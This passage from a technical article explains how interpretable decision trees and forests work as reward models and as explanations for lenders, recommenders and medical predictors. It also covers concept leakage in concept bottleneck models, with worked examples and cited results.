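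Top models were also scoring close to the maximum on RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when developers used the reward models in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. In most of its categories, a model has to find the one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%.

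Li's 27B base model scored 75.3 overall on RewardBench 2, but only 37.5 on following precise instructions. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 84.1. Dorka's system scored 76.7, which was 1.4 points above Li's base model; its lead on the original RewardBench was 0.1. Li's tree models are not in the published list of top models. RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reported results on both versions.

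### What a threshold of 0.03 means

Li reports that the 27B tree's root separates answers at helpfulness differences of about ±0.03. The human raters used whole points, so the difference between two of their ratings is a whole number, and thresholds of 0.03 and 0.97 both test whether answer 1 is at least one point more helpful. The network's ratings are continuous, so the exact threshold matters for them.

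Wang, Dong and colleagues kept answers on which raters differed by as much as two points in helpfulness, so a gap of 0.03 points is unlikely to correspond to anything a rater would notice. In practice, the root checks which answer the network rated as more helpful, with a small offset. Quoting the threshold to two decimal places makes the explanation look more precise than the ratings behind it.

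Differences of less than a point can be informative. When two answers had the same human helpfulness score, raters still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A continuous rating could capture some of the differences that whole-point scores miss.

RLHFlow's model card for the 27B version includes an example with a wide margin. The prompt is a word problem in which Jane shares nine apples equally with her two siblings. Answer 1 correctly divides by three, while Answer 2 forgets to count Jane and divides by two.

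| Rating | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.72 | −0.26 | 3.98 |
| Correctness | 3.79 | −0.24 | 4.03 |
| Coherence | 3.66 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Verbosity | 1.81 | 1.72 | 0.09 |

The model prefers answer 1. The helpfulness difference is more than 100 times the threshold at the tree's root, but a difference of 0.04 would pass the same test. Later tests can separate the two cases, and Li reports that the tree is over 85% confident when differences are large. Someone who reads only the first line of the path would miss this.

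The table also has ratings below zero, the bottom of the human scale, and a correctness difference larger than any two human ratings could produce. Li trained the rating layer to minimise squared error, which doesn't keep its outputs on the scale. The tree works normally with such numbers, but they aren't points a rater could have given.

### At most eight leaves

A tree three questions deep has at most 2³ = 8 leaves, so Li's model can output at most eight confidence levels. That is enough for RewardBench, which only requires a choice between two answers. With so few leaves, a person can also read every path in the top level and look for bad rules.

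Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, give an example of what such a reading can reveal. They trained a four-leaf tree to reward a simulated cart for balancing a pole while staying within a stretch of track, but the tree had no clear boundary for the cart's position. In the training examples, the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far, so the tree learned only the balancing part of the task. A neural network trained on the same examples would have the same problem, but nobody could see it by looking at the weights.

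Having few leaves is a bigger problem when developers use the tree to train a language model. Suppose they reward the model based on how confidently the tree prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. The reward doesn't change when an answer improves but stays in the same leaf, yet it jumps when a tiny improvement crosses a threshold. Kalra and Brown describe this problem for their own trees. Averaging over all the leaves makes the reward smoother, but then nobody can trace it to a few decisions.

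A somewhat larger tree may be a reasonable compromise. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) used trees with about 20 leaves to train agents to fly a simulated aircraft, and found the trees broadly competitive with neural networks. But those trees used measured features of the flight, not ratings from a network.

### Swapping the two answers

A sensible judge should prefer the same answer whichever one comes first. Write d for the list of rating differences. Swapping the answers turns d into −d, so a consistent tree must satisfy

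f(−d) = 1 − f(d).

The base model scores each answer separately and picks the higher, so its choice doesn't depend on which answer comes first. A tree fitted to score differences might choose differently when the order is reversed. For example, suppose a tree has one question and picks answer 1 if it leads on helpfulness by more than 0.03, and answer 2 otherwise. The network scores one answer 3.10 on helpfulness and another 3.08. If the 3.10 answer comes first, its lead is 0.02, so the tree picks the 3.08 answer. If the order is reversed, the lead is −0.02, and the tree picks the 3.10 answer. Lower questions in a deeper tree could correct this, but the log-loss rule doesn't require them to.

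The raters' choices could push a tree in this direction. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters may favour what they read last. If the second answers were better, the ratings should reflect that and the tree could stay balanced, but a habit of favouring the last answer could shift the thresholds away from zero.

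Training on every pair in both orders would reduce the problem. To remove it completely, a developer can run the tree both ways and average the results:

g(d) = ½ [ f(d) + 1 − f(−d) ].

This always gives opposite verdicts for opposite orders. The cost is that each verdict then has two paths to explain it.

Even a tree that passes the swap test can give inconsistent results for three answers. For example, a tree might pick the more helpful answer if the gap in helpfulness is over 0.03, and otherwise pick the more correct one.

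| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Q | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| R | 3.04 | 3.00 |

P beats Q and Q beats R on correctness, but R beats P on helpfulness because their gap is 0.04. Each path gives a clear reason for its own verdict, but together the verdicts don't identify a best answer. This matters for tests like RewardBench 2, where a model has to choose among four answers. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't produce a cycle like this.

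### Correlated ratings and the choice of root

In HelpSteer2, the human ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. A tree could therefore use either rating in place of the other and make mostly the same predictions. In the apple problem, a tree with correctness at the root would very likely also have picked answer 1, but the first reason in its path would have been different.

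When two sub-scores are this similar, chance can decide which one the tree splits on first. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, helpfulness alone predicts people's choice 800 times and correctness alone 790 times. If the two ratings favor different answers in only 60 of those pairs, helpfulness is right in 35 of the 60 and correctness in 25. In a new sample of the same size, correctness would be the better predictor roughly one time in ten. The tree would then have a different root and give different explanations, though its predictions would hardly change.

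Li's results suggest that the root is more stable than this in practice. Li refitted each judge's tree 100 times on resampled data and averaged how much each rating contributed. For the models that agreed most with people, helpfulness still contributed most, followed by correctness. Helpfulness was also at the root of both the 27B and the 8B reward trees. This is unsurprising because "helpfulness" was the raters' overall judgment of an answer, and they also said which answer they preferred in the same annotation task. The difference in helpfulness correlates at 0.90 with the strength of that preference. The explanation "people will prefer this answer because it is more helpful" therefore comes close to repeating the verdict.

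Even if the root is stable, helpfulness may not matter much more than correctness. Once a tree has split on helpfulness, correctness has little left to add, so its measured importance is low even if it would have predicted almost as well alone. Models that add up weighted ratings can rank the two differently. Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that gave their two reward models the best RewardBench scores. The larger model's weights were 0.74 for correctness and 0.30 for helpfulness, and the smaller model's were 0.80 and 0.65. Yet using helpfulness alone lowered the larger model's score by only 1.0%.

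So the order in which the tree asks its questions is weak evidence about which quality matters most. A developer explaining the apple verdict would do better to report that answer 1 led by about four points on both helpfulness and correctness, and that the tree tested helpfulness first.

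## When a forest of many trees can still be read

A tree with eight leaves fits on one page, but builders often prefer a forest because its predictions are steadier and usually more accurate. Some then call the forest interpretable because people can read each of its trees. *Designing Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2025), which presents a "glass-box" system for recommending films, argues for this reason that random forests are more transparent than deep networks. But it concedes that it is hard to summarise how hundreds of trees reach a decision together.

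If the lender used 500 trees, each six questions deep, applicant A's decline would involve 500 paths and up to 3,000 answers. Each path would correctly describe its own tree, but no single path would explain the decline, because the forest combines the results of all its trees. Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, called them "A+ predictors" but gave them an F for interpretability, as Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) recall in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*. Some forests are easier to interpret than that grade suggests.

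### Forests of one-question trees

Suppose each of the lender's 500 trees asks only one question. Each tree then depends on a single sub-score, so the lender can sort the trees by sub-score and add up each group separately:

F(s) = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f_k(s_k).

Each fᵢ is a step function, flat between thresholds with a jump at each one. The lender can chart each function, and the k charts together show the whole forest exactly, however many trees it has. To keep the example short, suppose the 500 trees use only five different thresholds and the forest approves anyone with a total above zero.

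| Sub-score | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud risk | At most 0.15 | +0.5 |
| Fraud risk | Above 0.15, up to 0.30 | +0.3 |
| Fraud risk | Above 0.30 | −1.5 |
| Repayment score | Below 0.40 | −1.7 |
| Repayment score | From 0.40, below 0.60 | −0.6 |
| Repayment score | From 0.60, below 0.75 | +0.6 |
| Repayment score | At least 0.75 | +1.1 |

Applicant A scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and is declined, while B scores 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4 and gets a loan. This forest makes the same decision as the lender's two-question tree for every possible applicant. A can also see from the forest, but not from the tree's path, that the low fraud risk counted in A's favour but not by enough.

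The drawback is that a step has the same height whatever the other score is. In the lender's records, the share of borrowers who repaid was 45% below a repayment score of 0.60 and 95% above it among low-fraud loans, but only 12.5% and 25% among high-fraud loans. A forest of one-question trees has to add the same number of points for both groups when the score crosses 0.60.

Deeper trees can treat the two groups differently, since a tree of depth d can capture interactions among up to d sub-scores. But they need more complicated charts. Li's reward model has five ratings, which make ten pairs, so a forest of depth-two trees on those ratings would need ten two-way charts. At depth three, it would need ten three-way charts, which are much harder to draw and read.

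### Few sub-scores, many trees

A forest that uses only two sub-scores can be shown on one map, however many trees it has and however deep they are. The lender can run the forest at every combination of fraud risk and repayment score in steps of 0.01, which takes 10,201 runs, and colour each point by the result. A would be a dot just below the line between "decline" and "approve". Staff could also look for odd patches, such as a place where a higher repayment score turns an approval into a decline.

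For three sub-scores, the lender could draw a stack of maps, one for each level of the third score. With five, the same grid would take more than ten billion runs, and there would be no good way to draw the results. So the number of sub-scores matters much more for these maps than the number of trees. The main weakness of a map is that it can miss a strip narrower than its grid spacing, which deep trees can create.

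### Averaging the paths

When there are too many sub-scores to plot, a common shortcut is to give one number for each. Palczewska and colleagues' method, for example, averages each input's contributions over the trees. On the lender's tree, A's contributions were +12.5 percentage points for fraud risk and −37.5 for the repayment score. A tree that tested the repayment score first, on the same records, would give +9.3 and −34.3. The averages are +10.9 and −35.9, which add up to −25, the difference between the overall repayment rate of 70% and A's 45%.

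These two numbers are easy to read, but they leave out the thresholds, so A can't tell what would change the decision. They also don't show interactions, because a contribution that depends on both scores goes to one or the other. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so an average near zero could mean either that the trees didn't use a sub-score or that it raised the output in some trees and lowered it in others.

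Amit and Gur (2024), in *eXplainable Random Forest*, define explainability by this kind of summary. The user lists which inputs the model should favour or avoid, and a search algorithm reweights the trees so that the forest's overall importance values match the list more closely. On most of their six data sets, accuracy fell gradually as they gave the match more weight. A user may have good reasons to want such a forest, but it is no easier to follow, because it has as many paths as before.

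### One rule for one case

A forest that predicts by majority vote gives the same result as long as more than half of its trees still vote for it. *LionForests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2019) uses this to turn many paths into one rule. It takes the trees that voted with the majority and looks for a smaller group of them, still more than half of the forest, whose paths use fewer inputs. For each remaining input, it then finds the range that all of those paths allow. If one path allows values up to 0.6, another allows 0.469 to 0.6 and a third allows 0 to 1, the range in the rule is 0.469 to 0.6.

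In one example, a 500-tree forest classified a banknote as fake. The rule from all the agreeing trees had four conditions, one of which limited an input to values from 1.82 to 2.13. The shortened rule had two conditions and allowed that input to range from −1.60 to 17.93. Across three data sets, the method removed an average of 21% of the inputs and 46% of the paths.

Some rules stayed long. One for heart disease went from thirteen conditions to nine, one of which required a maximum heart rate between 128.0 and 133.5. A patient could reasonably ask why that range matters, but it is in the rule only because some of the trees happened to have thresholds there.

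The rule also leaves out the margin of the vote. A prediction that won by 480 votes to 20 can get the same kind of rule as one that won by 251 to 249, and Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that dropping paths lowers the apparent probability of the result. Fixing a bare majority of the votes also doesn't guarantee the output of a forest that averages probabilities, because the average can go against the majority, as in the earlier example of three trees. Mollas and colleagues built their forests with scikit-learn, which averages probabilities.

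### How hard it is to find a short reason

A stricter approach is to look for a sufficient reason, a set of the case's own values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give an example with three trees that vote on whether a patient has heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
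- Tree 2 votes yes if circulation is poor and the patient's weight is over 75.
- Tree 3 checks circulation first. If it is good, the tree votes yes for blocked arteries, and if it is poor, the tree votes yes for chest pain.

The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes, so the forest predicts yes. Their paths use three facts, but blocked arteries and chest pain are enough, because with both, tree 3 votes yes whether circulation is good or poor. Shortening each path separately would not reveal this, because poor circulation is necessary in tree 3's path and becomes redundant only once we add the blocked arteries from tree 1's path.

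Finding such reasons is harder for a forest than for a tree. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that it is Dᴾ-complete to decide whether a set of values is a sufficient reason from which no value can be removed without breaking the guarantee. Such a set need not be the smallest sufficient reason. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is harder still, and repair a gap in an earlier proof.

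| Question | One tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is it sufficient with nothing to spare? | Polynomial time | Dᴾ-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most d inputs? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Polynomial time means, roughly, that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. For the other entries, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. One counterexample is enough to show that a set isn't sufficient, but an algorithm may have to rule out a huge number of combinations to show that it is. For the last question, it may also have to search through many candidate sets. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

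These are worst cases, and solvers are often much faster. Izza and Marques-Silva translate the forest into a logical formula and search for counterexamples with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. They tested forests of 100 trees on 32 data sets with 4 to 64 inputs. On a laptop, the average time per case was under a second for all but three of the data sets. On one with 64 inputs and ten classes, the average was 2.8 seconds and the slowest case took 14.6 seconds. Anchor, a popular method that finds approximate rules, took about 14 times as long on average.

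Those times are for finding reasons from which no value can be removed, which aren't necessarily the smallest reasons. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found the smallest sufficient reasons too hard to compute in practice. As a compromise, they propose the "majoritary reason", a set of the case's values that guarantees the votes of one fixed majority of trees. A simple algorithm finds such a reason by going through the case's values and dropping each one that isn't needed to guarantee those votes.

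Majoritary reasons can include unnecessary conditions. In one example, three trees identify *Cattleya* orchids from four features. For one orchid, fragrant flowers and a particular growth habit are enough to guarantee the result, but the other two features determine which trees form the majority. Two of the orchid's three majoritary reasons therefore include a third feature that makes no difference to the result.

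Bassan and colleagues also found that forests are easier to explain when they have few trees, because most of the explanations they studied then take only polynomial time to compute. Keeping each tree small doesn't help in general. Their algorithms take time that grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each, so three trees with eight leaves give 512 combinations, while 100 such trees give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

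That advice about computing explanations doesn't suit every composite prediction. For a forest of one-question trees, checking a reason is easy because you can set each free sub-score to its most favourable step. With A's repayment score fixed at 0.58, the best possible total is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the repayment score alone is sufficient for the decline. Having few sub-scores also helps. Two sub-scores have only four subsets, and a computer can check each one against every region between thresholds. The hardness proofs concern forests whose number of inputs can grow without limit, so they have little bearing on a forest with two or three.

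### One tree for the whole forest

A builder can replace the forest with a single tree instead of explaining one case at a time. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest tree that makes the same decisions as a given forest. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) stresses that the tree and the forest match on every possible input, not only on sample cases, so fidelity is 100% by construction.

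For the lender's forest of 500 one-question trees, the smallest such tree is the original two-question tree. The lender would get back a very short explanation but lose the points that showed how A's two scores weighed against each other.

Most forests don't simplify this well. A tree that copies a forest exactly has to reproduce its decisions even for combinations of inputs that never occur, and Vidal and Schiffer found that many regions of their trees didn't help classify real cases. Pruning the trees made them much simpler without making predictions worse on six data sets, but a pruned tree may no longer match the forest everywhere. The algorithm is also still hard to apply to larger data sets.

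### Ten rules on a scorecard

Liu and colleagues keep only a few of the forest's rules. Each path, or the first part of a path, is a candidate rule. Their program chooses at most K rules and their weights to minimise the squared error on the training data plus a small penalty on large weights. It can cut a six-condition path to one or two conditions, which most earlier rule-extraction methods could not do.

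They tried it on two large problems, predicting household income from survey answers and predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care. The income forest had 500 trees of depth six, or 32,000 rules, and the hospital forest had 1,000 trees of depth three. The table gives R² on new cases.

| Model | Household income | Intensive-care stay |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Full forest | 0.55 | 0.32 |
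| Ten rules | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Across 25 other data sets, cutting the forest to ten rules lowered R² by a median of about 10%, a small loss for such a large reduction. However, even the full hospital forest explained only about a third of the variation in how long patients stayed.

The result is a scorecard in which staff start with the average stay and add or subtract days for each rule that applies. Suppose a ventilated patient with ten kinds of diagnosis on record meets the conditions of three rules. One rule adds 2.93 days for ventilated patients with more than eight kinds of diagnosis and at least ten recorded breath volumes. Another adds 2.35 days for ventilated patients who did not start in the cardiac surgery unit and had no mask ventilation. A third subtracts 1.82 days for low airway pressure. Anyone can add these numbers to check the prediction, which is 3.46 days above average.

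The effect of a single input is harder to describe. Ventilation appears in four of the ten rules, each time combined with other conditions, so its effect varies from patient to patient. A reader could also mistake the rules for causes, but they only describe which patients tended to stay longer.

The program chooses rules by how well they predict the real outcomes rather than how well they agree with the forest, so the scorecard is a new model. It would be a surrogate if a hospital kept using the forest for its predictions.

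### A film recommender described as a glass box

*Designing Trustworthy Recommender Systems* keeps the whole forest and explains it with attributions and plots. The system looks for films with few ratings so far that will become popular. Its inputs include a film's age, genres and early ratings, and one sub-score for negative sentiment in the tags users give it. A linear model, not a neural network, produces this sub-score. The model is trained to predict whether the person who wrote a tag gave the film two stars or fewer, and a film's sub-score is the highest that any of its tags receives.

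A film counts as a hit if it ends up with at least 60 ratings and an average of at least 3.0, and its negative-sentiment score is below 0.6. In the data, 3.51% of the films were hits. The forest separated hits from other films with an area under the curve of 0.92, compared with 0.91 for a boosted forest, 0.89 for logistic regression and 0.86 for a small neural network. At a recommendation cut-off of 0.77, 58% of the films the forest recommended were hits, and it found about 42% of all hits.

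Readable inputs and good predictions went together here, but the forest itself is not easy to read. The builders considered forests of 100 or 200 trees, with depth limits from 10 to 25. Their main tool is TreeSHAP, which divides a forest's output into one contribution per input. They call it exact, and it is for the kind of contribution it defines, but a list of contributions doesn't show how the forest combined its inputs to reach that output. For one borderline film, LIME indicated that the density of early ratings had helped, while TreeSHAP indicated that it had hurt.

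The explanations also conflict on the sentiment score. In the TreeSHAP summary, high negative sentiment lowers a film's predicted chance of success, and the paper concludes that the score works as a safety guardrail. But when the builders varied the score for 50 films and kept everything else fixed, the average prediction rose from 0.56 to 0.70 as negative sentiment went from 0 to 0.2, then levelled off. Films with many early ratings kept a high predicted chance even at scores close to 1. The paper's definition of a hit excludes films with a score of 0.6 or more, so the forest had failed to learn a rule built into its training labels.

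This is a useful discovery that would have been hard to make by reading 100 paths. The builders respond by keeping a separate rule that blocks films with high negative scores. They explain the rise by saying that a score of zero means users have said little about a film. However, their procedure gives films without tags the median score, not zero. A more likely cause is that a film's score comes from its worst tag, so a film with many tags has more chances to get a high score. If so, the "negative sentiment" score partly measures how much attention a film has received, which would help to predict a hit.

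## Sub-scores that carry more than their names say

Someone who read a path through the film recommender's forest and took the name "negative sentiment" literally would probably have been misled, even though the path was exact. Any sub-score can mislead people in this way, for several reasons.

The lender's fraud network might often be wrong, giving honest people a high fraud risk. It might also be accurate but rely on the wrong evidence. For example, if most past fraud came through one website, the network could flag everyone who applied there and ignore all signs of a false identity. A third possibility is leakage, where the exact value of the score contains information about the final answer that has nothing to do with fraud. Suppose the network gives honest homeowners a fraud risk of about 0.05 and honest renters about 0.12. Both numbers mean that fraud is unlikely. But if homeowners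 repay more often, the lender's tree can split at 0.08 to sort applicants by home ownership, while the path still shows only "fraud risk above 0.08".

If the lender compared the scores with known cases of fraud, it would notice a network that is often wrong, but it could easily miss one that leaks or uses the wrong evidence. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, illustrate these problems with photographs of celebrities. A model might detect a necktie that isn't there and use it to tell men from women. Or its score for "young" might respond to a basketball team's name in the picture, which helps predict that the person is a man. They tested concept bottleneck models that had learned their concepts from labels produced by other AI models instead of people. The accuracy of the concepts was not strongly correlated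 with their quality on other measures, including leakage.

### Concepts that say nothing about the label

The clearest demonstration of leakage uses a concept that should be useless for predicting the label. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) made a data set of points on a plane, drawn from four clusters. Each point has a true-or-false concept and a yes-or-no label. A network can easily learn the concept from a point's position, but the label is "yes" half the time whether the concept is true or false.

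The table shows the centres of the four clusters. The soft scores come from a simplified network that uses only a point's height h and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−h).

| Height | Concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | No | 0.12 | No |
| −1 | No | Yes | 0.27 | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.73 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.88 | Yes |

The hard score always matches the concept but is useless for predicting the label. A tree that splits the soft score at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 predicts every label correctly, yet its paths would refer only to the concept, which is unrelated to the label.

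In the real experiment the clusters were spread out, so the scores were less tidy. The top-level model gave each new point the most common label among the three training points with the closest scores. Averaged over 20 runs, it got 85.6% of labels right with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. Since the concept carries no information about the label, the difference must come from leakage.

Leakage can occur even when the network, as here, was trained only on the concept and not on the label. The network's score becomes more extreme as a point gets further from the line between "yes" and "no", and the clusters lie at different distances from that line. The score therefore keeps some information about the layout of the original data, which the top-level model can use.

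Lockhart and colleagues also repeated Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every remaining digit. Accuracy was still 67.3% with soft scores, compared with 50.5% with hard scores.

The obvious solution, rounding every score to yes or no, can also remove information that a score should have. In another data set, all the points with one of the labels come from two clusters that lie on top of each other, so it is impossible to tell whether the concept is true of them. A score near 0.5 is correct for these points, and it also reveals their label. Soft scores reached 99.7% accuracy on this data, while hard (rounded) scores reached only 51.9%.

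Lockhart and colleagues compromise by running the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averaging the rounded results. A score of 0.5 then means that half the results were rounded to 1. This method gave 95.2% accuracy on the overlapping clusters but only 49.7% on the data with the useless concept, as it should. Without the rounding, accuracy on the data with the useless concept went back up to 83.7%.

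### Leakage in bits

To say how much a score leaks, researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer y. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two things, written I, is the average amount by which learning one of them reduces your uncertainty about the other. It is 0 if they are unrelated.

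Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where c is the hard score and ĉ the soft one. Suppose you already know the yes-or-no answer. Leakage is how much the exact score then reduces your remaining uncertainty about the final answer. In the table of clusters, knowing the concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and the exact score removes all of it. The leakage is 1 bit, the most that is possible for a yes-or-no label.

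Suppose a lender has made 100 loans to honest applicants, of whom 50 were homeowners with a fraud score of 0.05 and 50 were renters with a score of 0.12. Of these, 45 homeowners and 25 renters repaid. Because 70% of the whole group repaid, the entropy of repayment is 0.88 bits when the lender knows only that an applicant was honest. Splitting the group at a fraud score of 0.08 gives an entropy of 0.47 bits for the homeowners and 1 bit for the renters, an average of 0.73. The fraud score therefore leaks 0.15 bits of information about repayment.

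The formula gives the same 0.15 bits even if renters do commit fraud more often and 0.12 is a reasonable estimate of their risk. It includes everything in the exact value that helps predict the outcome, even justified uncertainty about the concept. Researchers disagree about whether all of this should count as a fault.

They also disagree about whether rounding always stops leakage. Lockhart and colleagues say it does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from Mahinpei and colleagues that rounded scores leak too, though less. Part of the disagreement is about what c stands for. If c is the network's own score after rounding, the rounded score can't add anything to it, but if c is the true answer, the rounded score can still leak through its mistakes. For example, if most of the honest people the fraud network wrongly flags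 later default, a "yes" from the network predicts default better than the true fraud record does.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals with what the true concept reveals. They distinguish two kinds of leakage. A score leaks about the task if

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y),

and it leaks about another concept if

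I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

In their example, a label is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. The concepts are unrelated, and each is true half the time. The true value of concept 1 then provides 0.31 bits about the label and none about concept 2. If a network's score for concept 1 drifted until it copied the label, it would provide 0.81 bits about the label and 0.31 bits about concept 2, so it would leak extra information about both.

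Parisini and colleagues found this kind of drift in jointly trained networks, where λ sets the weight given to concept errors. At λ = 1, the scores for concept 1 started to vary with the label and concept 2. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the label's more than concept 1's.

They also give a hypothetical medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the network can learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor would then think a recommendation was based on the grade when it was partly based on signs of spread.

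Standard training does little to prevent this. It rewards a network for making each concept recoverable from its score, but not for keeping other information out, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the worst case, the value that represents one concept could encode the entire input. They measure the excess as I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the value Zⱼ still gives about the input X once the concept Cⱼ is known. This includes information that doesn't help predict the final answer, so it is at least as large as the leakage about that answer. To reduce the excess, they add a training penalty that pushes each value towards one that could be predicted from its concept alone.

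### A tree that shows where the leak is

The lender can't tell from a total in bits which decisions a leak affects. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried comparing a tree trained on hard scores with one trained on soft scores, and found that such trees can be impossible to compare. Even if both split first on the same concept, a different threshold sends different cases down each branch, and the trees may have nothing in common below that split.

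Their solution is to grow the soft tree out of the hard one:

1. They train a network to predict the concepts and, separately, a decision tree on the true yes-or-no values. Every leaf of this tree must hold some minimum number of cases.
2. For each leaf, they take the concepts that its path tested and replace their hard values with the network's probabilities. The other concepts keep their hard values. They then try to grow a subtree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of cases.
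3. They attach any subtrees they find to the original tree. A new case goes down the hard tree first and then through the subtree at its leaf, if there is one.

The hard tree had already stopped splitting under the same size limit, so if a subtree can now split the leaf, the soft values must have made the split possible. The size of the leak is the split's information gain, calculated as for the homeowners and renters: the leaf's entropy minus the weighted average entropy of the two groups after the split. For example, a leaf for honest applicants would get a subtree with the question "Is fraud risk at most 0.08?", marked as a leak of 0.15 bits.

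Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested the method on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, but kept only 45 of the 112 attributes to imitate an incomplete list of concepts. With those attributes, the hard tree could not distinguish red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. The subtree separated most of them by checking whether the network's probability for "solid breast pattern" was below 70%, as it usually was for red-bellied woodpeckers. After looking through photographs of both species, Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this is because the red-headed woodpecker's breast is completely white, while the red-bellied one's often has orange dots.

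This leak is fairly easy to understand. The network gives "solid" a lower confidence when the breast has dots, and that lower score helps to identify the species. But a reader who doesn't know that the percentage is the network's confidence could easily take "solid breast pattern: below 70%" to mean that less than 70% of the breast is plain.

They ran the same comparison on handwritten digits, with concepts such as length, thickness and slant, each rated small, medium or large. The table gives the share of cases each model got right.

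| Model | Birds | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Hard tree with soft subtrees | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Soft tree | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| Hard tree with subtrees from a jointly trained network | 56.6% | 83.2% |
| Black box | 84.4% | 100.0% |

The digits show leakage most clearly. The jointly trained network predicted the concepts less accurately than the separately trained one (83.4% against 89.9%), yet its final accuracy was much higher (83.2% against 47.2%). Better measurements of length and slant can't explain the higher final accuracy. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo gave errors in the concepts a thousand times more weight, concept accuracy rose to 90.6% and final accuracy fell to 50.7%.

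The soft tree's result on birds is harder to interpret. The soft tree beat the hard tree by nine points with the same network, but it was trained sequentially and the hard tree independently, so some of its advantage may come from adjusting to the network's usual mistakes. A hard tree trained on rounded predictions would help separate this effect from that of using soft scores, but the comparison doesn't include one.

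The hard tree still got 46.5% when given soft scores, because a tree trained on zeros and ones treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. A leak affects decisions only if the top-level model has learned to use it. More recent results on all 112 bird attributes, in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), fit this. Soft and hard scores gave almost the same accuracy, 63.9% and 64.4%, when the two layers learned independently. When the layers learned jointly, soft scores gave 70.8% and hard scores 65.0%. All four models predicted the attributes equally well, at 95.6%.

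Galliamov and colleagues also added a penalty on the information that the concepts contain about the input. They report that this substantially reduced leakage, but the accuracy of the jointly trained soft model rose to 72.7%. So a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model leaks more.

### How far to trust a measured leak

The subtrees can also show how a leak differs between groups of cases. In a smaller digit task with only 6, 8 and 9, a split on the soft score for "large length" on one of the hard tree's 15 paths gained 0.230 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. With scores from a jointly trained network, the split on the same path gained 0.968 bits and accuracy reached 80.7%. A lender could use such figures to decide which paths need a warning.

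However, the amount of leakage depends on how far the hard tree was allowed to grow. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also predicted whether intensive-care patients would recover or die, using concepts for how badly each organ system was impaired. When every leaf had to hold at least 150 patients, they found a leak among patients with moderately impaired kidneys, who were more likely to live if the network gave the "moderate" rating a probability above 80%. When the minimum was 70, the hard tree could split these patients by the condition of their heart and circulation, and the leak disappeared.

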